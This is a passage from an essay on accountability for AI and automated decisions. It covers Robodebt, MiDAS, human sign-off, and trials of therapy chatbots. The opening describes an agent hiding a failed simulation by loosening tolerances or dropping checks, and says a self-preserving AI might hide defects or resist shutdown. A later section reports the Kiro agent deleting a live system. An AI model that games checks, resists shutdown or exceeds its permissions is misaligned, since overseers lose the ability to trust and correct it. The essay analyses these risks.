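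The paper's example is an agent that has to fix a failed physics simulation. It could make the job finish by loosening a tolerance or dropping a diagnostic check, which would hide the evidence that something was wrong. The agent might do this even if it could predict that outcome, because it has no future of its own to protect. Similarly, if a clinic rewards an AI system for short waiting lists, the system might learn to classify urgent patients as routine.

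One reply is that society regulates an autopilot's manufacturer and the airline, and nobody expects the autopilot itself to fear punishment. DeBardeleben thinks this is partly right, but adds that liability must lead to controls before the software acts, or it "arrives mainly as a postmortem fact". DeBardeleben mainly proposes that the process that suggests an action should not be the only one to approve and audit it. The controls should also get stricter as the possible harm grows and becomes harder to reverse.

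Giving AI systems something to lose could make matters worse. A system that valued its own survival might hide its defects or resist being shut down. People already hide mistakes for similar reasons. A nurse who fears losing her licence has a reason to be careful, but also a reason not to report a mistake that nobody else noticed.

A company can also use testing to make up for some of the fear that an automated system lacks. It can run a triage system on 10,000 old cases before the system sees a patient, which no hospital can do with a nurse. This weakens the objection, at least where the outcome is easy to check. The objection is stronger in work like counselling, where old cases may not show what the right decision was and the company may never learn that a client who stopped logging in had come to harm.

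### Compensation, deterrence, explanation and apology

In 1994 Charles Vincent, Magi Young and Angela Phillips published a survey of 227 British patients and relatives who were taking legal action over medical injuries. Some wanted money, but respondents also wanted an explanation, wanted staff or organisations to be held to account, and wanted to prevent the same thing from happening to others.

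Companies can supply compensation more easily than any other part of accountability. A company with enough insurance will pay more reliably than most individuals could, and a no-fault scheme could compensate patients who would never go to court.

Deterrence is also possible, but it depends on the conditions in the table. Fining a company won't immediately make its software more careful, but it may lead the company to fix an error in every copy at once, whereas disciplining a nurse mainly changes how that nurse behaves.

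An explanation is harder to provide. A company can explain why it deployed a system, how it tested it and what it knew about the risks. It may even be able to rerun the case, which is impossible with a human decision. The model law requires companies to keep a snapshot of each version for two years so that inspectors can do this. But the requirement doesn't cover parts that the company can't access, such as another company's general-purpose language model, and those parts may be the ones that made the decision. The two years may also run out before the insurance does, so a patient could still have a valid policy to claim on after the record that would support the claim is gone.

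A client's family can ask a counsellor why she closed a case. She may sincerely misremember her reasons, but her answers can still reveal that she never read the file. Kun defines accountability to include this kind of discussion, along with the power to demand information and impose sanctions, and observes that accounts of accountable AI often leave out the discussion. A company can send somebody to answer questions, but that person will know only what the records contain.

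Companies can apologise in a limited sense, by admitting that they were wrong, compensating the patient and promising to change. The University of Michigan's hospitals began doing this in the early 2000s, and Allen Kachalia and colleagues found in 2010 that new claims had fallen from about 7 to 4.5 per 100,000 patient encounters. The study had no comparison group, however, and claims were also falling elsewhere in Michigan. But an executive's apology acknowledges the company's decisions. If an AI system decided that their son was not at risk, and the family wants an apology from whoever made that decision, nobody can give them one.

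## Whether a human who signs off on AI decisions keeps real discretion

If a counsellor had approved the AI system's decision that a client was not at risk, the client's family would at least have someone to ask for an explanation or an apology. Many organisations have a person approve what an AI system produces. A radiologist confirms a report that software drafted, a claims doctor approves a refusal, and a tutor approves a message before the pupil sees it. Requiring this approval may protect few jobs, but it could still protect patients, claimants and pupils if the people who sign can change the outcome.

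Supporters of human sign-off expect the reviewer to notice unusual cases, overrule the system when needed and answer for the result. Critics think reviewers often lack the time, information or authority to do this, so they take the blame without having real discretion. Medsker and Virmani (2026) argue in *The accountability vacuum* that a required review step often shields the organisation from liability, because it can cite the review as a legal defence while the reviewer is held at fault.

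### Why front-line officials have discretion

In *Street-Level Bureaucracy* (1980), the classic account of this kind of judgement, the political scientist Michael Lipsky argued that teachers, police officers and welfare workers make policy as well as carry it out, because their individual decisions add up to the policy people experience. For example, the law may require benefit claimants to attend appointments, but a caseworker decides whether a late bus excuses a missed one.

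Lipsky thought officials needed this discretion because people's situations vary too much for any rulebook to cover. But *Street-Level Bureaucracy* also describes how officials, who never have enough time, ration their attention, favour the clients most likely to succeed and fall back on stereotypes.

One argument against discretion is that it allows bias. In 2009 Sanford Schram and colleagues gave welfare case managers in Florida descriptions of hypothetical clients. A record of past non-compliance made the case managers more likely to recommend a penalty if the client was black, but not if she was white. Discretion also leads to inconsistent decisions, which a fixed rule would at least avoid. *Refugee Roulette*, a 2007 study of US asylum decisions, found that Colombian applicants in Miami had a 5% chance of success with one judge and an 88% chance with another in the same building.

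Someone still has to write the rules that automated systems apply. In 2002 Mark Bovens and Stavros Zouridis described how Dutch agencies had automated student grants and traffic fines, and argued that discretion had passed from caseworkers to the people who designed the systems. A bad rule harms everyone it covers, not just the people on one biased caseworker's caseload.

### Robodebt

Australia's Robodebt scheme automated the assumption that people earn money evenly over time. From about July 2015 to November 2019, the government took benefit recipients' incomes from tax records, spread them evenly over the period they covered, and compared the result with what each person had reported every fortnight. People had to explain any discrepancy, and those who failed to do so owed a debt, according to the Federal Court of Australia's *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (Robodebt settlement)*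 (2026).

For example, a woman might earn A$1,000 a fortnight for half a year, lose her job, and correctly report no income for the 13 fortnights she spends on benefits. Her tax record would show A$13,000 for the year. Averaging would assign A$500 to every fortnight, so she would appear to have hidden income while unemployed. A caseworker with her payslips would spot the mistake in minutes. Under Robodebt, she had to find the payslips herself and prove the average wrong.

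The government unlawfully claimed at least A$1.763 billion from about 433,000 people and recovered about A$751 million from some 381,000 of them. An error rate is hard to define. Every debt based only on averaging lacked a proper legal basis, so in law the failure rate was 100%, but some of these people may still have been overpaid. The judge also noted many documented deaths connected to the debts.

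The Robodebt royal commission referred six people to Australia's National Anti-Corruption Commission (NACC), which announced in March 2026 that two of them had engaged in serious corrupt conduct (NACC, 2026). NACC's *Operation Myrtleford Investigation Report* (2026) found that Mark Withnell intentionally misled officials who were preparing the proposal for a Cabinet committee in 2015, and that Serena Wilson intentionally misled the Ombudsman in 2017. Monash Lens' *NACC investigation into Robodebt reveals public service corruption* explains that NACC referred neither of them for prosecution because it lacked enough admissible evidence. NACC cleared Scott Morrison, social services minister in 2015 and later prime minister, because he was entitled to rely on his department's advice. SBS's *Human services officials breached code of conduct over robodebt, taskforce finds* reports that a separate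 taskforce found 97 breaches of the code of conduct by 12 current and former public servants.

Redress is still under way. The government refunded or cancelled debts and paid about A$112 million in a first settlement. In June 2026 the court approved another A$475 million, which about 125,000 registered claimants will share, according to SBS. After the lawsuit's funder takes A$35 million, that averages about A$3,500 each. According to Services Australia's *New robodebt class action settlement*, fixed payments are expected between October 2026 and March 2027. Claimants who chose an individual assessment will wait until at least mid-2028.

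### Michigan's MiDAS

Michigan's unemployment agency used software called MiDAS to automate accusations of fraud. The US District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan described MiDAS as "by no means a marvel of artificial intelligence". When the software found a mismatch between an employer's wage records and a person's benefit claim, it sent that person a questionnaire. Anyone who didn't reply within 10 days online, or 14 days on paper, lost by default. Certain multiple-choice answers also led to a finding of fraud, according to *Patti Cahoo v. SAS Institute, Inc* (2023), a ruling by the federal appeals court for the Sixth Circuit.

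The plaintiffs also alleged that MiDAS automatically found fraud if someone reported no income for any week of a quarter in which they had earned something. If so, MiDAS shared Robodebt's basic flaw, because both systems used income over a long period to judge what people had earned in a short one. Justia's *Cahoo v. SAS Analytics Inc* (2019), a summary of an earlier ruling, adds the plaintiffs' allegation that many questionnaires went to dormant online accounts.

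News reports usually give MiDAS's error rate as 93%. That figure comes from a partial review, in which the state rejected 20,965 of the first 22,427 fraud findings it examined, according to Michigan Building Trades' *Enhanced state reviews take second look at false unemployment claims* (2017). The completed review covered cases involving 49,910 people between October 2013 and August 2015. It appears in the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *Michigan's unemployment agency completes review of fraud determination cases* (2017), which distinguishes between findings that involved an investigator and findings that didn't:

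| How the agency reached the fraud finding | Cases reviewed | Share reversed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| By computer alone | 40,195 | 85% |
| By computer, then referred to an investigator | 22,589 | 44% |

Investigators may well have prevented some mistakes. But the agency did not refer cases at random, and those it referred may have had stronger evidence of fraud. Even with an investigator, 44% is a very poor record. In most of the reversed cases, people had received money they weren't entitled to but had not meant to defraud anyone, and a missing questionnaire is weak evidence of intent.

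Carr (2024), in *Case Over the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's Faulty Automated System Finally Settled*, reports that the accused people had wages and tax refunds seized, and that some lost their homes or went bankrupt. Few individuals were held accountable. The Cahoo lawsuit originally named three contractors and 19 staff members. By 2023 only two supervisors remained among the staff defendants, and the appeals court gave them immunity because no earlier ruling had clearly made such forms and appeal procedures unlawful. Claims against two contractors were still pending then. The agency's new head of unemployment insurance had said in 2017 that her approach was "not to place blame or take credit".

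The agency was refunding more than $20.8 million by August 2017. The Michigan Supreme Court ruled in 2022 that victims could also claim damages, and the state then agreed to pay $20 million, according to Michigan Public (2022). A judge gave final approval in January 2024, and about 3,200 people were due to be paid within months, according to Bridge Michigan (2024). That is about 6% of the people in the agency's review. One reason for the low share is that people qualified only if the state seized their wages or other assets on or after 9 March 2015, according to a news report in the AI Incident Database.

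### Reviewers who follow wrong advice

Robodebt and MiDAS show what can happen without a person judging each case, but not how many mistakes a reviewer would have caught. To measure that, researchers have to give reviewers wrong advice and see whether they catch it.

In the best-known experiment of this kind, from 2023, Thomas Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to classify mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system, and deliberately made some of the suggestions wrong. Inexperienced radiologists chose the right category 79.7% of the time when the suggestion was right and 19.8% of the time when it was wrong. For very experienced radiologists, accuracy fell from 82.3% to 45.5%. These gaps combine the benefit of good suggestions with the harm of bad ones, so they overstate the harm.

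A randomised trial from 2025 found a smaller effect with a language model. Ihsan Qazi and colleagues gave 44 doctors in Pakistan six written cases along with ChatGPT's recommendations. For half of the doctors, the researchers planted errors in three of the six recommendations. These doctors scored 73% on average for their diagnostic reasoning, compared with 85% for the others. The errors evidently affected their reasoning even though all the doctors had taken a course on using AI.

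Reviewers can be bad at catching an AI system's errors and still do better with the system than without it. In a Swedish trial of more than 100,000 women, Veronica Hernström and colleagues (2025) found that AI-supported breast screening detected 29% more cancers than the usual reading by two radiologists, with a 44% lower reading workload. This is a good argument for using the AI but a weaker one for relying on the radiologist's approval as a safeguard, because the trial didn't measure how often radiologists corrected the AI when it was wrong.

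Reviewers may also lose the skill they need. Bauer cites a 2025 study of experienced endoscopists. After they began using AI, the rate at which they found adenomas (growths that can become cancerous) when working without it fell from 28.4% to 22.4%. Other researchers dispute that AI caused the fall, and the study carries a correction. Bauer's model also implies that reviewers get less practice at catching errors as AI improves. If AI fails in 10% of radiology cases, radiologists would have to work through 92% of cases themselves to maintain their skill, so AI would save them little time.

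### Feeling responsible for a crash

Sign-off is also supposed to make someone feel that the decision is theirs. In *Don't blame me*, Faas, Uth and colleagues (2026) tested this with 274 people who each supervised a simulated delivery drone through ten short flights. Whenever the drone got into trouble, six possible actions appeared on the screen, and the participant had seven seconds to pick one or reject them all. A simulated AI system greyed out the actions it classified as unsafe, leaving six, four, two or one to choose from, depending on the group.

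The right action was available on each of the first nine flights, but on the tenth, every action led to a crash. Participants then rated statements such as "I was responsible for the crash of the drone" on a scale from 1 to 7.

People with only one available action felt much less responsible than people with two, four or six, and those three groups did not differ significantly from one another. The paper reports test statistics rather than effect sizes, but dividing each statistic by 273 (the sample size minus one) gives a rough effect size. By that measure, the number of available actions accounts for about 36% of the variation in how responsible people felt, which is a large effect. It accounts for 21% of the variation in whether they thought they had caused the crash, and 7% in how well they thought they could foresee or understand it. The groups did not differ significantly in how much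 they blamed the system's developer.

Faas and colleagues conclude that people feel responsible as long as they have a meaningful choice. The tenth flight suggests that people can also feel responsible without one, because those with two or more buttons felt responsible for a crash that none of the buttons could have prevented. An organisation could therefore make its reviewers feel responsible by giving them options that change nothing, and Faas and colleagues warn designers against such "pseudo-choices".

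The experiment also raises doubts about what the human added, because accuracy improved significantly only in the group with a single action, where the AI had left nothing to decide. Feeling responsible is also not the same as being accountable, and professionals might behave differently from the participants, who were mostly novices at a simulated task with no real consequences.

### Explaining a decision that someone else made

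Some workers have to explain decisions they didn't make. Lee, Lee and Mutlu (2026), in *From Tool to Agent*, interviewed 16 US workers, including five bank staff whose automated systems approved or refused loans. These staff had to explain refusals to customers, often without knowing the reasons. One loan officer recalled being able to say only "I don't know man, I'm sorry" after one of two friends in very similar situations got a loan and the other didn't.

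Two branch managers mentioned customers whose bankruptcies had followed medical problems, insurance problems or natural disasters. They thought the system had not accounted for this context, but it gave them few ways to record an exception or change the result. Lipsky's caseworkers might have bent the rule for these customers.

The six healthcare workers in the study were in a much better position because they made the final decision themselves, and overruling the AI was a normal part of their job. A third group, who worked in or under AI-assisted management, fell in between. A recruiting director could reject the system's recommendation, but said doing so "feels like the decision that needs defending". Agreeing with the system required no explanation. Doctors may feel similar pressure if they worry about how a jury would view overruling an AI.

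The sixteen interviews show that job titles and formal approval rights are a poor guide to discretion, since the recruiting director and the doctors could all say no but faced very different consequences for doing so. Sixteen interviews are too few to show how common any of these arrangements is.

### Who absorbs the blame

The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish uses the term "moral crumple zone" for a person who takes the blame for a system they barely control. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. In Elish's account, the nearest human operator absorbs the blame for a failure, which protects the technology and the organisation behind it.

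Medsker and Virmani apply this to an outage at Amazon in December 2025. An AI coding agent called Kiro was assigned to fix a defect but instead deleted and rebuilt a live system, which caused a 13-hour outage for customers in mainland China. Amazon attributed the outage to user error because an engineer's permissions had been too broad. That explanation has some basis, since the permissions were a human mistake. But Amazon's rule that two people must approve changes had never covered AI agents, and the engineer had no chance to stop Kiro.

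Robodebt and MiDAS fit the idea less well. Most decisions had no reviewer, so there was no front-line worker to blame, and investigators and lawyers pursued senior officials, supervisors and contractors. Adding a reviewer might have prevented many false accusations, but it might also have given those in charge somebody junior to blame.

### Minutes per case

Stanford Law School's *AI and the Accountability Lag*, an essay from August 2026, explains why sign-off tends to weaken as organisations use more AI. AI can easily produce more decisions, but reviewing each one properly still takes a person's attention. The essay gives the example of the US health insurer Cigna, whose doctors reportedly used a system called PXDX to deny claims in batches, at an average of 1.2 seconds per claim.

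The table shows how this can happen to a reviewer who has seven hours a day for cases that each take ten minutes to read properly.

| Cases per day | Time available per case | Share one reviewer can read properly | Reviewers needed to read them all |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 20 | 21 minutes | 100% | 1 |
| 100 | 4.2 minutes | 42% | 3 |
| 1,000 | 25 seconds | 4.2% | 24 |
| 21,000 | 1.2 seconds | 0.2% | 500 |

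The reviewer's duties and signature are the same in every row. Properly reviewing 21,000 cases a day would take 500 people, whose salaries could easily cancel out the savings from using AI.

The essay proposes tracking "accountability elasticity", which is how much an organisation's capacity to explain, stop and correct decisions grows as it makes more of them. If cases rise from 100 to 1,000 a day and reviewers from three to six, decisions grow by 900% and reviewers by 100%, so the elasticity is about 0.11. The time available per case falls by 80%.

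This argument assumes that somebody has to review every case, which isn't always true. In the Swedish trial, AI sorted the scans by risk, and two radiologists still read the riskiest ones. Sorting helps only if the system can tell which cases it is likely to get wrong. Organisations can also check a random sample. Review overturned 85% of the computer-only findings in MiDAS, so a careful reading of 20 random files would have exposed the problem in a morning. But a sample of 20 has about a 98% chance of missing a fault that affects one case in 1,000, so finding rare errors still takes much more checking.

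More review would probably not have fixed Robodebt, because people had already found the error but couldn't make the government stop. The Federal Court found that the government kept the scheme going despite legal advice that income averaging was unlawful and numerous tribunal decisions rejecting it.

### What to measure

Organisations could settle much of this dispute by publishing what their reviewers do, starting with how often they override the system. Override rates can mislead, however. In 2006 Heleen van der Sijs and colleagues found that doctors overrode between 49% and 96% of drug safety alerts, which could mean that the doctors were careless or that the alerts were useless.

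A low override rate is just as ambiguous. Suppose an AI system makes 1,000 decisions, 50 of them wrong, and the reviewer overrides 50. If the reviewer overrides the 50 wrong decisions, no errors remain. If the reviewer picks at random, the overrides correct two or three errors on average and make 47 or 48 correct decisions wrong.

A more useful measure is therefore how often reviewers override decisions known to be wrong. Airports already test security staff this way, using software that inserts pictures of weapons into X-ray images of real bags. A hospital or benefits office could also plant errors among its cases, provided it removed them before they affected anyone.

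Time per case is easy to record, but an average can hide how reviewers divide their time. A reviewer who averages two minutes might spend 20 minutes on each difficult file and a few seconds on the rest, which could be sensible. Spending two minutes on every file would be more worrying. It would also help to know how long a careful reviewer needs without seeing the AI's answer.

Authority to refuse is harder to quantify. Medsker and Virmani argue that a written policy isn't enough and that the system itself must be unable to act until the reviewer agrees. Researchers could check whether a system works this way, whether reviewers can record an exception that changes the result, and whether they have to justify only their disagreements. They could also track the careers of people who override often. Apart from the career data, much of this information is probably already in software logs. Even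 MiDAS showed whether a staff member had edited a file.

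## Whether the human relationship changes outcomes

A reviewer can have plenty of time and full authority to overrule an AI system without meeting the person the decision is about. Pugh would say the patient or pupil has still lost something, because nobody involved in the decision knows them.

That view claims that people value a human relationship, that it improves their health or education, and that only a human can supply it. Each claim could be true without the others. For example, a man might prefer a human therapist but recover just as well with software. Or he might need a relationship to recover, but get enough of one from an AI system that remembers what he told it last week.

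### The alliance between therapist and client

Psychologists call the working relationship between therapist and client the therapeutic alliance. They typically measure it with questionnaires in which clients report whether they trust the therapist and whether the two of them agree on goals and how to reach them.

In 2018 Christoph Flückiger and colleagues combined 295 studies covering more than 30,000 courses of therapy. According to *Psychotherapy Works*, the correlation between alliance and outcome was 0.278, so alliance accounts for about 8% of the variation in outcomes. If both measures are normally distributed, about 59% of clients with an above-average alliance would have an above-average outcome, compared with 41% of those with a below-average alliance.

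The correlation doesn't show that a good alliance helps clients recover. Most of the studies measured alliance once, during treatment, when some clients may already have been recovering and liked their therapist more because of it. The review *The impact of working alliance in managing youth anxiety and depression* describes a 2014 study by Webb and colleagues in which alliance predicted later changes in depression but was also linked to earlier improvement. Alliance and improvement may therefore each affect the other. Another possibility is that clients who get on easily with people both rate their therapist highly and recover faster.

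Other evidence suggests that the alliance does some good. *Therapeutic Alliance in Technology-Based Interventions for the Treatment of Depression* reports a study of people who used an internet programme alongside their usual treatment. Those with a better alliance after three weeks improved more, even after the researchers controlled for early improvement. Therapists who build better alliances on average also get somewhat better results. Clients' personalities are a less likely explanation for this, since each therapist sees a range of people, but these therapists may be more skilled in general. Researchers can't randomly assign clients to get on well with their therapist, which is partly why the question remains open.

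### What Therabot's users gained

Researchers can, however, randomly assign people to software. In 2025 Michael Heinz and colleagues at Dartmouth College published the first randomised trial of a therapy chatbot built on generative AI. They recruited 210 US adults with depression, generalised anxiety or a high risk of an eating disorder, then gave 106 access to the chatbot, Therabot, and put the other 104 on a waiting list. The app prompted its users daily for four weeks, and they could use it for another four.

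After eight weeks, scores on a 27-point depression scale had fallen by 7.9 points among users of the Therabot chatbot and 4.2 points among people on the waiting list, according to The Mental Elf's *GenAI chatbots can treat clinical level mental health symptoms*. Dartmouth's announcement, *First Therapy Chatbot Trial Yields Mental Health Benefits* (2025), describes the drop among Therabot users as an average reduction of 51%. But because people on the waiting list also improved without Therabot, only about 3.7 of the 7.9 points can be attributed to the chatbot. Even that figure may overstate its effect, because everyone knew which group they were in.

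Users also rated their alliance with Therabot about as highly as patients in other studies rate theirs with human therapists. This is evidence against the claim that only a human can produce the trust and cooperation that alliance questionnaires measure. It is weaker evidence than a direct comparison, since the trial had no human-therapist group and its participants may have been unusually open to AI.

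Staff still read Therabot's replies after it had sent them, and contacted participants when something was wrong. They intervened 15 times over safety concerns and 13 times to correct inappropriate replies. Participants sent an average of 260 messages each, so staff intervened about once per 1,000 messages. A product with a million similar users would need roughly 264,000 interventions over the same period, and a consumer chatbot may have no staff to make them.

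*Exploring Real-World Use of AI Chatbots for Mental Health Support* cites a survey in which 24% of US adults said they had used a language model for mental health support, although developers did not build general-purpose chatbots for this. When the trial came out, Heinz said that no generative AI was ready to work in mental health fully on its own.

### AI compared with group therapy

A waiting list can show only whether software is better than waiting. Shoshani, Gurfinkel and colleagues (2026), in *Attachment, loneliness, and social support as moderators*, also compared a chatbot with human-led therapy. They randomly assigned 977 distressed Israeli university students to a chatbot called Kai, to group therapy or to a waiting list. After 12 weeks, the average scores had changed as follows (higher scores are worse):

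| Group | Anxiety before | Anxiety after | Depression before | Depression after |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Kai | 7.2 | 6.3 | 7.6 | 6.7 |
| Group therapy | 7.5 | 8.7 | 8.2 | 7.9 |
| Waiting list | 7.5 | 8.7 | 7.9 | 8.9 |

Kai's advantage over group therapy on anxiety was about two points, but less than half of that came from Kai's users improving. The rest came from the students in group therapy getting worse, as much as those on the waiting list did. For depression, Kai's advantage was small and not significant by the trial's threshold.

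The averages don't show some larger changes. Among students whose anxiety was above the clinical cutoff at the start, 57% of Kai's users fell below it, compared with 10% of those in group therapy.

But the group therapy did not reduce anxiety, so it is a poor stand-in for a good therapist. About 20 students shared one psychologist for 90 minutes a week, or four and a half minutes each. Kai was available at any hour, and students used it for an average of 82 minutes a week. Licensed clinicians also reviewed conversations that Kai's software flagged as risky. The lead author has a commercial interest too, since HCPLive identifies Anat Shoshani as chief psychologist at Kai.ai.

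*Efficacy of a Conversational AI Agent for Psychiatric Symptoms* (2026), apparently another report on the same trial, found that students who felt a stronger alliance with Kai also improved more. That finding has the same problem as the research on human therapists, since students may have warmed to Kai because they were feeling better.

The wider evidence is less favourable to chatbots. *Generative AI Fails to Prove Standalone Therapy Value* (Yesil, 2026) summarises a review of 20 randomised trials. On average, generative AI reduced depression by 0.21 standard deviations, a small effect that was no longer significant under a stricter statistical test, and had no significant effect on anxiety. Fourteen of the trials had a high risk of bias, and few followed people for more than three months. Another meta-analysis, *The effectiveness of AI-based cognitive behavioral therapy chatbots*, found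 a larger effect on depression (0.40) but almost none on anxiety. Kai's result on anxiety therefore looks unusual. *AI Chatbots Fail to Lower Maternal Mental Distress* (Yesil, 2026) reports that anxiety and depression did not fall among new and expectant mothers who had access to a chatbot for a year.

Other researchers have compared what AI and human therapists do in a session. Limbic's *A Cognitive Layer Architecture to Support Large-Language Model Performance in Psychotherapy Interactions* reports that 227 people had a live session with a general language model, the same model with Limbic's clinical software added, or a licensed therapist. Twenty-two clinicians then rated the transcripts without knowing which was which. Limbic, which sells the software, says the results show that AI can match and exceed the best therapy. Dolan (2026), in *Study finds AI chatbots can conduct basic therapy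 sessions*, describes research in which chatbots showed remarkable empathy but struggled to adapt their techniques to the individual. However, a good rating for a session doesn't show that the client recovered.

### Empathy with an AI label

People seem to value a reply more if they think it came from a person. In nine experiments with more than 6,000 participants, Matan Rubin and colleagues (2025) used AI to write empathic replies to people who had described an emotional situation. They told some participants that a human wrote the reply and others that AI did. Participants rated the replies as more empathic and supportive when they thought a human had written them. The label mattered most for replies that expressed shared feeling or care, which fits the view that people want someone to care about them as well as understand them.

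A 2024 study by Yidan Yin, Nan Jia and Cheryl Wakslak found that replies written by AI made people feel more heard than replies written by humans, but that people felt less heard when they knew a reply came from AI.

These experiments support the claim that people value a human source, but they mostly measured reactions to brief exchanges. A client who finds a reply slightly less warm may still recover just as quickly.

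### Therapy feedback under true and false labels

Stockholm University's *AI or human?* (2026) describes a Swedish trial that tested whether the human relationship changes outcomes. Researchers assigned 263 adults with social anxiety to six groups. Four groups took a nine-week online course and got weekly written feedback on their homework from either AI or a human therapist. Half of these participants knew who was writing to them. The researchers told the rest that AI feedback came from a human, or that human feedback came from AI. A fifth group took the course without feedback, and a sixth was on a waiting list.

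In a trial comparing AI and human feedback, average scores on a social anxiety scale fell from around 40 to about 28 with AI feedback and about 26 with human feedback. Neither who wrote the feedback nor whether it was labelled as AI or human made a measurable difference to symptoms, side effects or how strong the relationship felt. Before the trial, about three in four participants had expected to do better with a human. Some people who received AI feedback wrote back that nobody had ever understood them so well.

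This is the most direct evidence against the claim that only a human can supply a helpful relationship, but the trial was too small to show that AI feedback is as good. ISRCTN's *Can artificial intelligence provide effective feedback in online therapy for social anxiety?* (2026), which appears to be the trial's registration, set a target of 480 people and counted AI as no worse if the gap was smaller than 0.30 standard deviations. If the standard deviation was 12 points, that margin is 3.6 points. If the groups were also about equal in size, a rough 95% confidence interval around the observed two-point gap would run from 1.5 points in AI's favour to 5.5 points in the therapists' favour, so the trial can't rule out a gap larger than the margin.

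The margin is generous. The researchers expected human or AI feedback to improve results by 0.46 standard deviations compared with no feedback, so AI feedback could lose almost two-thirds of that benefit and still pass the test. The university says a larger study will look at whether human and AI feedback are fully equivalent.

The labels may not have worked well either. Participants mostly leaned towards AI when asked afterwards who had written their feedback, including many who had a human therapist. Only those who had a human therapist and had been told so tended to think a human had written it, and even they were unsure. The trial therefore shows little about what happens when people are confident that a person is reading their homework.

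A psychologist also checked each of the AI's messages before it went out, though none needed changes. The human therapists communicated only in writing, in messages of a few hundred words, which is a task that suits AI. No trial has yet compared AI with the very different relationship a client has with a counsellor they have seen in person for two years.

### Doctors, nurses and midwives who know the patient

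Most of the evidence on whether relationships affect physical health comes from studies of continuity of care, which means seeing the same clinician over time. In 2018, Denis Pereira Gray and colleagues reviewed 22 studies of continuity with doctors, and 18 found significantly lower death rates among patients with more continuity.

Hogne Sandvik and colleagues studied about 4.5 million people in Norway, where nearly everyone has a named general practitioner (GP). People who had kept the same GP for more than 15 years had 25% lower odds of dying during the year studied, and 28% lower odds of an emergency hospital admission, than people in their first year with a new GP.

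The researchers adjusted for differences between patients, but people who keep a doctor for 15 years may still differ from those who don't in ways that aren't in the records. For example, someone in failing health may move to be near a daughter and so change doctors shortly before dying. The change of doctor would then look dangerous even if it did no harm.

In nursing research, it is also hard to tell whether continuity of care improves outcomes. Chenjuan Ma and colleagues found in 2021 that people with dementia who saw many different nurses during home care were about a third more likely to return to hospital than those who usually saw the same ones. But patients who are getting worse may need extra visits at short notice from whichever nurse is free, so their decline could explain both the changes of nurse and the return to hospital.

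A 2024 Cochrane review by Jane Sandall and colleagues combined 17 randomised trials, involving more than 18,000 women, that compared care from the same midwife or small team of midwives throughout pregnancy and birth with other arrangements. This continuity of care raised the share of women who gave birth without instruments or surgery from 66% to 70%, and cut caesareans from 16% to 15%. It made little or no difference to premature births, although the 2016 version of the review had found a reduction.

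Continuity of midwife care probably improves some results modestly. The trials don't show that the relationship is the reason, because the midwives who stayed with the same women often also worked in a different way.

Continuity studies also provide little evidence about whether the clinician has to be human. A doctor who has known a patient for years remembers what is normal for him, and the patient may be more willing to tell her about something embarrassing. An AI system with his full record could also remember what is normal for him, perhaps better than she can. But none of these studies tested whether he would tell it as much or take its advice as seriously.

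### A second year with the same teacher

A similar test is possible in schools, because some pupils happen to get the same teacher twice. In 2018 Andrew Hill and Daniel Jones found small gains in test scores among such pupils in North Carolina's elementary schools. Leigh Wedenoja, John Papay and Matthew Kraft found a gain of about 0.02 standard deviations in Tennessee, enough to move an average pupil from the 50th percentile to about the 51st. The Tennessee pupils also missed fewer days of school and were suspended less often.

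Both teams tried to account for schools matching certain pupils with certain teachers, but neither could assign teachers at random. Roland Fryer ran a randomised experiment on a related question in 50 elementary schools in Houston. Half of the schools had teachers specialise in their strongest subjects, so each teacher taught more pupils and spent less time with each. Test scores fell. Fryer's explanation is that teachers knew their pupils less well and so taught them less effectively, which outweighed the benefits of specialising.

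This result supports Pugh's worry about schools that leave the teaching to AI and keep only human advisers. It doesn't show that such schools would fail, because an AI tutor could spend far more time with each pupil than a specialist teacher can. Trials of AI tutoring are a better test of whether they would. Test scores alone don't justify keeping the same teacher, because the gain is only 0.02 standard deviations. The improvement in attendance and behaviour may matter more, particularly for pupils close to dropping out.

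### Loneliness and heavy use

Even if AI helps with anxiety or homework, it could leave people more isolated. Earp and colleagues warn that AI companions may encourage unhealthy dependence and give people unrealistic expectations of human relationships. For example, someone used to instant, patient replies at 3 a.m. may become disappointed in friends who can't offer the same.

In 2025 Cathy Mengying Fang and colleagues, from the MIT Media Lab and OpenAI, published a four-week experiment in which 981 people used ChatGPT every day. Those who used it more tended to be lonelier by the end, to socialise less and to depend on it more emotionally. But the researchers randomly assigned only the kind of conversation and whether it was spoken or written. Participants chose how long to use it, so the experiment can't show that heavy use made anyone lonely.

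In the Kai trial, Shoshani and colleagues measured loneliness before anyone had used the chatbot. The loneliest students went on to write about twice as much to it as the least lonely (roughly 2,500 words a week against 1,200). Heavy users would therefore be lonelier on average even if the software had no effect on loneliness. The lonelier students also had larger reductions in anxiety, but the trial didn't treat loneliness as an outcome, so they may have remained just as lonely.

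Some people like AI support partly because no other person is involved. Huang, Stodolska and Sultana (2026), in *Emotional Support with Conversational AI*, analysed Reddit discussions in which users said they liked AI because it was always available, didn't judge them and couldn't be burdened by their problems. Users also described becoming dependent on it. People who post about this on Reddit are not typical of all users, and their accounts can't show whether AI replaced their friends or made up for a lack of friends.

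To find out whether AI companions replace time with other people, researchers would have to change how much people use them. In an experiment published in 2020, Hunt Allcott and colleagues paid people to deactivate Facebook for four weeks, which slightly improved their well-being. Researchers could similarly pay heavy users of AI companions to stop for a month, and record whether they saw more of other people. They would need to support anyone who became distressed, since some participants might be giving up their main source of comfort.

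### A trial that would settle most of this

The most useful trial would randomly assign people to AI alone, AI with a named human, or a human alone, and follow them for a year. The named human would be the same person throughout, speak to the client regularly, and be able to change or stop the treatment. Some evidence suggests that AI with a named human could work well. *Generative AI Chatbots Could Take Over Our Emotional Lives* reports that digital programmes can lose up to 96% of their users when no human guides them. Habicht (2025) found promising results from adding an AI support tool to human-led group therapy, but the study was observational and had an author from the company behind the tool.

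Researchers comparing AI with human treatment should measure outcomes from the day someone asks for help. Waiting lists for social anxiety treatment in Sweden exceed six months, according to the ISRCTN trial registry. A trial that started at the first session would leave out the suffering during the wait, and so would miss one of AI's main advantages, which is that it can be available sooner.

The researchers should also record harms in every group, including suicide attempts, worsening symptoms, dependence and lost contact with friends. No ethics board would allow AI to treat distressed people without someone watching for emergencies. But when that person steps in, as happened 28 times in the Therabot trial, the participant is no longer being treated by AI alone. The researchers could therefore count each intervention as a harm that AI alone would have risked.

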